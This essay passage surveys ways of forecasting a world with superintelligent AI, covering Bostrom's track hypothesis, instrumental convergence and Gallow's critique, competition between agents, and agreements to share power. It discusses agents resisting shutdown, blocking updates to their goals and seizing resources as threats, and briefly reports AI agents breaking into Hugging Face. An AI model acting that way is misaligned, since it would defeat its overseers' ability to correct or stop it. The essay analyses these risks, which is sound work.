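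His example from computer science is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and working through the gates in order gives its output. In this problem, the circuit comes as a short description that may stand for an enormous network. If each gate has a label of 100 binary digits, there can be about 10^30 gates, and a computer processing 10^18 a second would need about 40,000 years to work through them. Computer scientists have proved that no method for ordinary computers solves every case efficiently. Nielsen wrote that this is also true of quantum computers, which most experts would expect but nobody has proved.

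If physicists one day replace today's laws, the new theory will still have to agree with the old one wherever experiments have tested it, and it can bring new limits, as Einstein's did when it replaced Newton's. A more serious objection to predicting from physical limits is that they rule out few of the outcomes people care about. The speed of light would be the same whether machines cured every disease or killed everyone. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

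### The track hypothesis

Knowing the machines' values helps predict what they will do within those limits. Bostrom argued in 1998 that people might know these values in advance because people will build the machines. If the builders make no serious mistake, a superintelligence will have and keep the values they give it, and will have the technology to reshape the world to fit them. Influential people are likely to hold only a fairly small number of different values when it is built. Each value has an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" is that the world will get onto a track towards one of these end states and stay on it.

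Bostrom also predicted that, whichever track the world takes, a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because almost any goal can use more matter and energy. At half the speed of light, the colonised region would be 100 light-years across after a century. He rejected Vinge's suggestion that people see no aliens because advanced civilisations are too strange to interact with.

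Sending probes to other galaxies would take surprisingly little energy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach. The minimum energy needed to accelerate a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. But they suggest an international agreement not to send such probes for the time being, so they do not regard this expansion as inevitable.

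The track hypothesis depends heavily on the builders making no serious mistake. Developers train a modern AI system, a neural network, on examples and rewards rather than writing values into it line by line, and the resulting behaviour may be consistent with several different goals. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, seem to have pursued a goal other than their assigned task.

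Builders may also not have decided what they want an AI system to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president orders something that might be unconstitutional, how sure must the system be before it refuses? Until someone answers questions like this, even a perfectly obedient system has no definite instruction to follow in such cases.

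### Means that suit many goals

A forecaster who doesn't know a machine's goal might still predict some of the means it will use. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued this in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It will calculate more if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has better software and more computers. The same things would help a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. One concrete prediction is that a superintelligent agent will try to stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal.

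In his 2014 book, Bostrom used this idea to outline an argument that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default, since people might threaten the machine's plans and are made of matter it could use. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow replies that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather computers.

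Gallow then asks what a machine would do if its desires were completely random. Each possible world W gets a number, D(W), for how much the machine wants it. The numbers are independent of each other, and none is expected to be higher than the rest. The machine chooses the action A with the highest expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ_W P_A(W) · D(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the machine does A. If it has only two options, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, it is equally likely to prefer either.

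With more options, the machine is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible outcomes is scored by their average, which is usually middling and so less likely to be the highest. Suppose one action has a single certain outcome, and two others each have ten equally likely outcomes. If the machine's desires follow a normal distribution, it chooses the certain action about 43% of the time and each of the others about 28% of the time.

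The machine is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose that if it keeps them, it can later choose between *a* and *b*, but if it changes them, it will certainly choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two of the three possible outcomes, so if its desires are random, it will keep them two times out of three.

For a similar reason, the machine tends to prefer actions that give it more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for any of 99 others, today's prize will be its favourite only one time in a hundred. But this does not mean it will try to stay alive. Gallow describes a machine that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Because playing can lead to more choices, random desires make the machine more likely to play.

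Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources, developing technology or improving one's own mind. He does find some other biases, but concludes that they only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. He thinks people will have to study what real AI systems want, if they want anything.

This is a strong objection to predicting danger from intelligence alone. But random desires are a poor model of machines that companies build for particular jobs, a concern Gallow considers fair but sets aside. A company that wants an agent to finish month-long projects will probably reward it for finishing them, and the agent cannot finish if it is switched off or runs out of computing power. Convergence may therefore be a better guide to trained agents than to agents with random desires. But using it this way requires the forecaster to assume something about the agents' goals, which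 the argument was meant to avoid.

Other critics question parts of the argument. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents need to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. This is plausible for an agent that just changes its mind, but less so for one that plans ahead. If a machine wants paperclips at nine o'clock and knows that an update at ten will make it want staples, it has a reason at nine to block the update.

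*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument for instrumental convergence must explain what it means to "promote" a goal. One possible explanation is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. The paper finds that the existing accounts it considers do not support the dangerous form of convergence.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that machines might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare them with states, which seek power but do not necessarily wipe out their rivals, and may care a little about people in other countries. Even slight concern might be enough if the machines had to give up very little to spare people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could use the whole Solar System might easily leave it alone. They would have to give up much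 more to spare people while they still depended on the Earth's mines and power stations.

### Competition and selection

If many agents compete, a forecaster can ask which will prosper instead of what each one wants. Suppose a thousand groups can settle other stars, but only one wants to. After a few centuries, its descendants will own all the settled stars. Bostrom's colonisation wave could therefore happen even if nearly everyone was against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that star systems seem easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers might keep them indefinitely.

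Hanson used economic reasoning in a similar way. He expected uploaded human minds to remove the biological limits on how fast the workforce can grow. If a copy of a skilled worker costs £1 an hour to run and employers pay £20 an hour for its work, owners will make more copies to earn the difference, and competition between them will push pay down towards £1. Predicting this does not require understanding what the copies are thinking.

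Economic reasoning can still lead to conflicting predictions. Hanson argued that faster thinking reduces some costs only once, so world output would jump and then grow at its previous rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to keep accelerating, because AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year while human research effort grows by about 4%. At those rates, if AI systems start by doing 1% as much research as people, total research rises by 28% in the first year and reaches about seven times its original level after two. Which prediction is right depends on how long chips and software keep improving, and on whether more research raises output.

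A forecaster also needs to know what competition rewards. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that countries that neglect safety will get ahead, and that more careful ones will lower their standards to keep up. But they expect buyers to prefer truthful AI models, so competition would improve the advice people get. They also warn that leaders may dislike and ignore correct advice. If many buyers are like that, competition will reward flattery.

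Selection arguments fail if a single system has no rivals. It could pay its copies whatever it liked, leave the stars alone, or use half its energy on something useless for a million years, and no competitor would replace it. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several independent agents. A treaty binding all the agents could have a similar effect. Competition is therefore a better guide if there are many rivals, and the track hypothesis is better if one system dominates. Anyone who doesn't know which to expect should have limited confidence in either method.

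### Predicting only what matters

Humans might need only a few correct predictions about superhuman machines to thrive alongside them, just as Finney's insects thrive alongside people without understanding them. A farmer outside a city run by machines would need to know whether they wanted her land, how much electricity would cost, and whether they would keep their contracts, but not to follow their mathematics.

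However, insects acquired their instincts through natural selection over millions of years, and people would have far less time to adapt. Instincts can also fail when people set out to eliminate a particular insect. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle, and the females normally mate only once. Scientists bred huge numbers of sterile males and released them from aircraft. Many females mated with them and laid eggs that never hatched, and by the early 1980s the scientists had eliminated the fly from the United States.

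Finney's comparison is therefore most encouraging if the machines are mostly indifferent to people. It also sets a low standard for success, since a cockroach species can thrive even if most cockroaches die young.

### Whether unpredictability removes the reason to act

Bostrom argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, people would have no reason to try to steer it, because they could not tell whether their actions would make the result better or worse.

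This follows only if the ignorance is complete. Suppose a safety law would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 52%. The outcome would still be almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the law could be well worth passing. To influence the outcome deliberately, people need some idea of what difference their actions make, which they can have without being able to predict the result.

Transpolitica includes practically unforeseeable outcomes in its definition of the Singularity but still argues for urgent action beforehand. It gives the example of a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger set off by random radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but everyone knows the explosion will be devastating. The example is a good reply to people who want to wait until the date is certain, but it does not refute Bostrom, because people know what nuclear bombs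 do. Someone completely ignorant about the Singularity would not know whether the trigger was connected to a bomb or a firework display.

Sandberg complained that people say nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity and then stop thinking, as religious believers do when they say "It is the Will of God". He thought the claim also made people feel helpless. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the subject, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

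Sandberg's objection does not show that the future is predictable, because a belief can discourage people and still be true. But people can often predict what a capable agent will achieve even when they cannot predict its actions, as Vingean uncertainty implies. The claim that the future is totally unpredictable therefore needs a better argument before anyone uses it to end a discussion.

### Several scenarios and a watch for symptoms

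In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, Vinge (2005) advised an audience of computing specialists to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each, rather than rely on any single grand projection or any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated. People could then take advantage of opportunities and might even prevent some futures.

He offered four scenarios. In the first, computers stop working everywhere because so many machines depend on similar chips. In the second, hardware stops improving and programmers spend their time maintaining old software. The third is the Singularity, which he thought was the most likely non-disastrous future. In the fourth, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere.

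Some of these scenarios have signs to watch for. If programs keep growing but bring fewer benefits, and enormous software projects keep failing, progress may be levelling off. Other scenarios suggest precautions, such as Vinge's wish to encourage hobbyists who work without semiconductors, in case the chips fail. He thought they might save civilisation, though they would not save many lives.

Vinge admitted that his approach could not cover every surprise. He claimed only that it gave people more flexibility than betting on one vision of the future. The approach is more useful before the Singularity than after. He compared his remarks about software after the Singularity to a tadpole's thoughts on managing wetlands.

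Mitchell Porter suggested a more systematic method in the 1998 debate. Planners would list the questions that distinguish one scenario from another, such as whether one system dominates or many compete, and use each question as an axis of a grid. An empty cell would represent a kind of future nobody had considered. With ten yes-or-no questions, the grid has 1,024 cells, which is too many to plan for separately, so it makes sense to look for precautions that help in many of them. A paper copy of a country's property records would be useful if chips failed, if hackers changed the files, or if people one day had to prove to a machine what they owned.

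People are more likely to respond to symptoms if they agree beforehand what to look for. Otherwise each advance may seem too small to justify a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a clearly defined "trigger point", such as the automation of half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads is one possible measure, but it covers only one company, and people still supervise that work. Whoever set the trigger would have to decide whether 50% on such an index was enough.

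### What to settle beforehand

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems cannot wait for superintelligence to solve them, though they agree that others can. Their argument answers one objection to making detailed plans, which is that superintelligence will make them unnecessary. According to this objection, if a superintelligence's goals conflict with human goals, it will take over and the other plans won't matter, and if its goals are the ones people intended, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. The only thing worth working on now would therefore be getting the goals right.

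| Problem | When to work on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly later | AI may soon do far more than people could do now |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly later, with a few experts now | It will probably arrive late |
| People using AI to seize power | Now | They may not need superintelligence, and could control it once it arrived |
| Agreements to share power | Now | A winner would have little reason to share |
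| Settling other stars | A temporary ban now, detailed rules later | Better advice may become available |

Some preparations also take years, however intelligent the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century of technological and political change after 1925 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. But politicians would still have needed time to learn, and elections would have followed their usual timetable.

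Agreements to share power are easier to make before anyone knows who will win. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of controlling everything after the Singularity and its rival has an 80% chance. Suppose also that each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so each extra bit adds less than the last. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth about 0.45 to the weaker country, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. For the stronger country, a guaranteed 80% share is worth about 0.89, compared with 0.8 for its chance of winning everything. Both countries would therefore benefit from agreeing to share.

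Once one country controls superintelligence, however, it would do better by breaking the agreement, so the agreement is useful only if it can still bind that country. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such promises credible, though they hope AI could help. An AI system that refused to help its owner break the agreement might be enough, but the other country would need good evidence that the system would refuse, which requires knowing the system's goals.

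Early decisions can also preserve mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for influencing the next significant international agreement on space because the last one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, but a bad rule could last just as long. They also say new concepts are even harder to predict than new technologies. For example, a law on the rights of digital minds could depend on a theory of consciousness that researchers later reject.

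Temporary rules reduce this risk, as do rules that take effect only under certain conditions. For example, countries could agree now to restrict claims on resources in space once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's economy.

Some measures would probably help in many futures, such as training officials to use AI before a crisis. It is harder to judge the proposal that developers speed up some AI research now to make the fastest period of change less extreme. This might give institutions more time to react during that period, but dangerous systems would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them. Someone who cannot tell which effect would be larger has no good reason to support the proposal.
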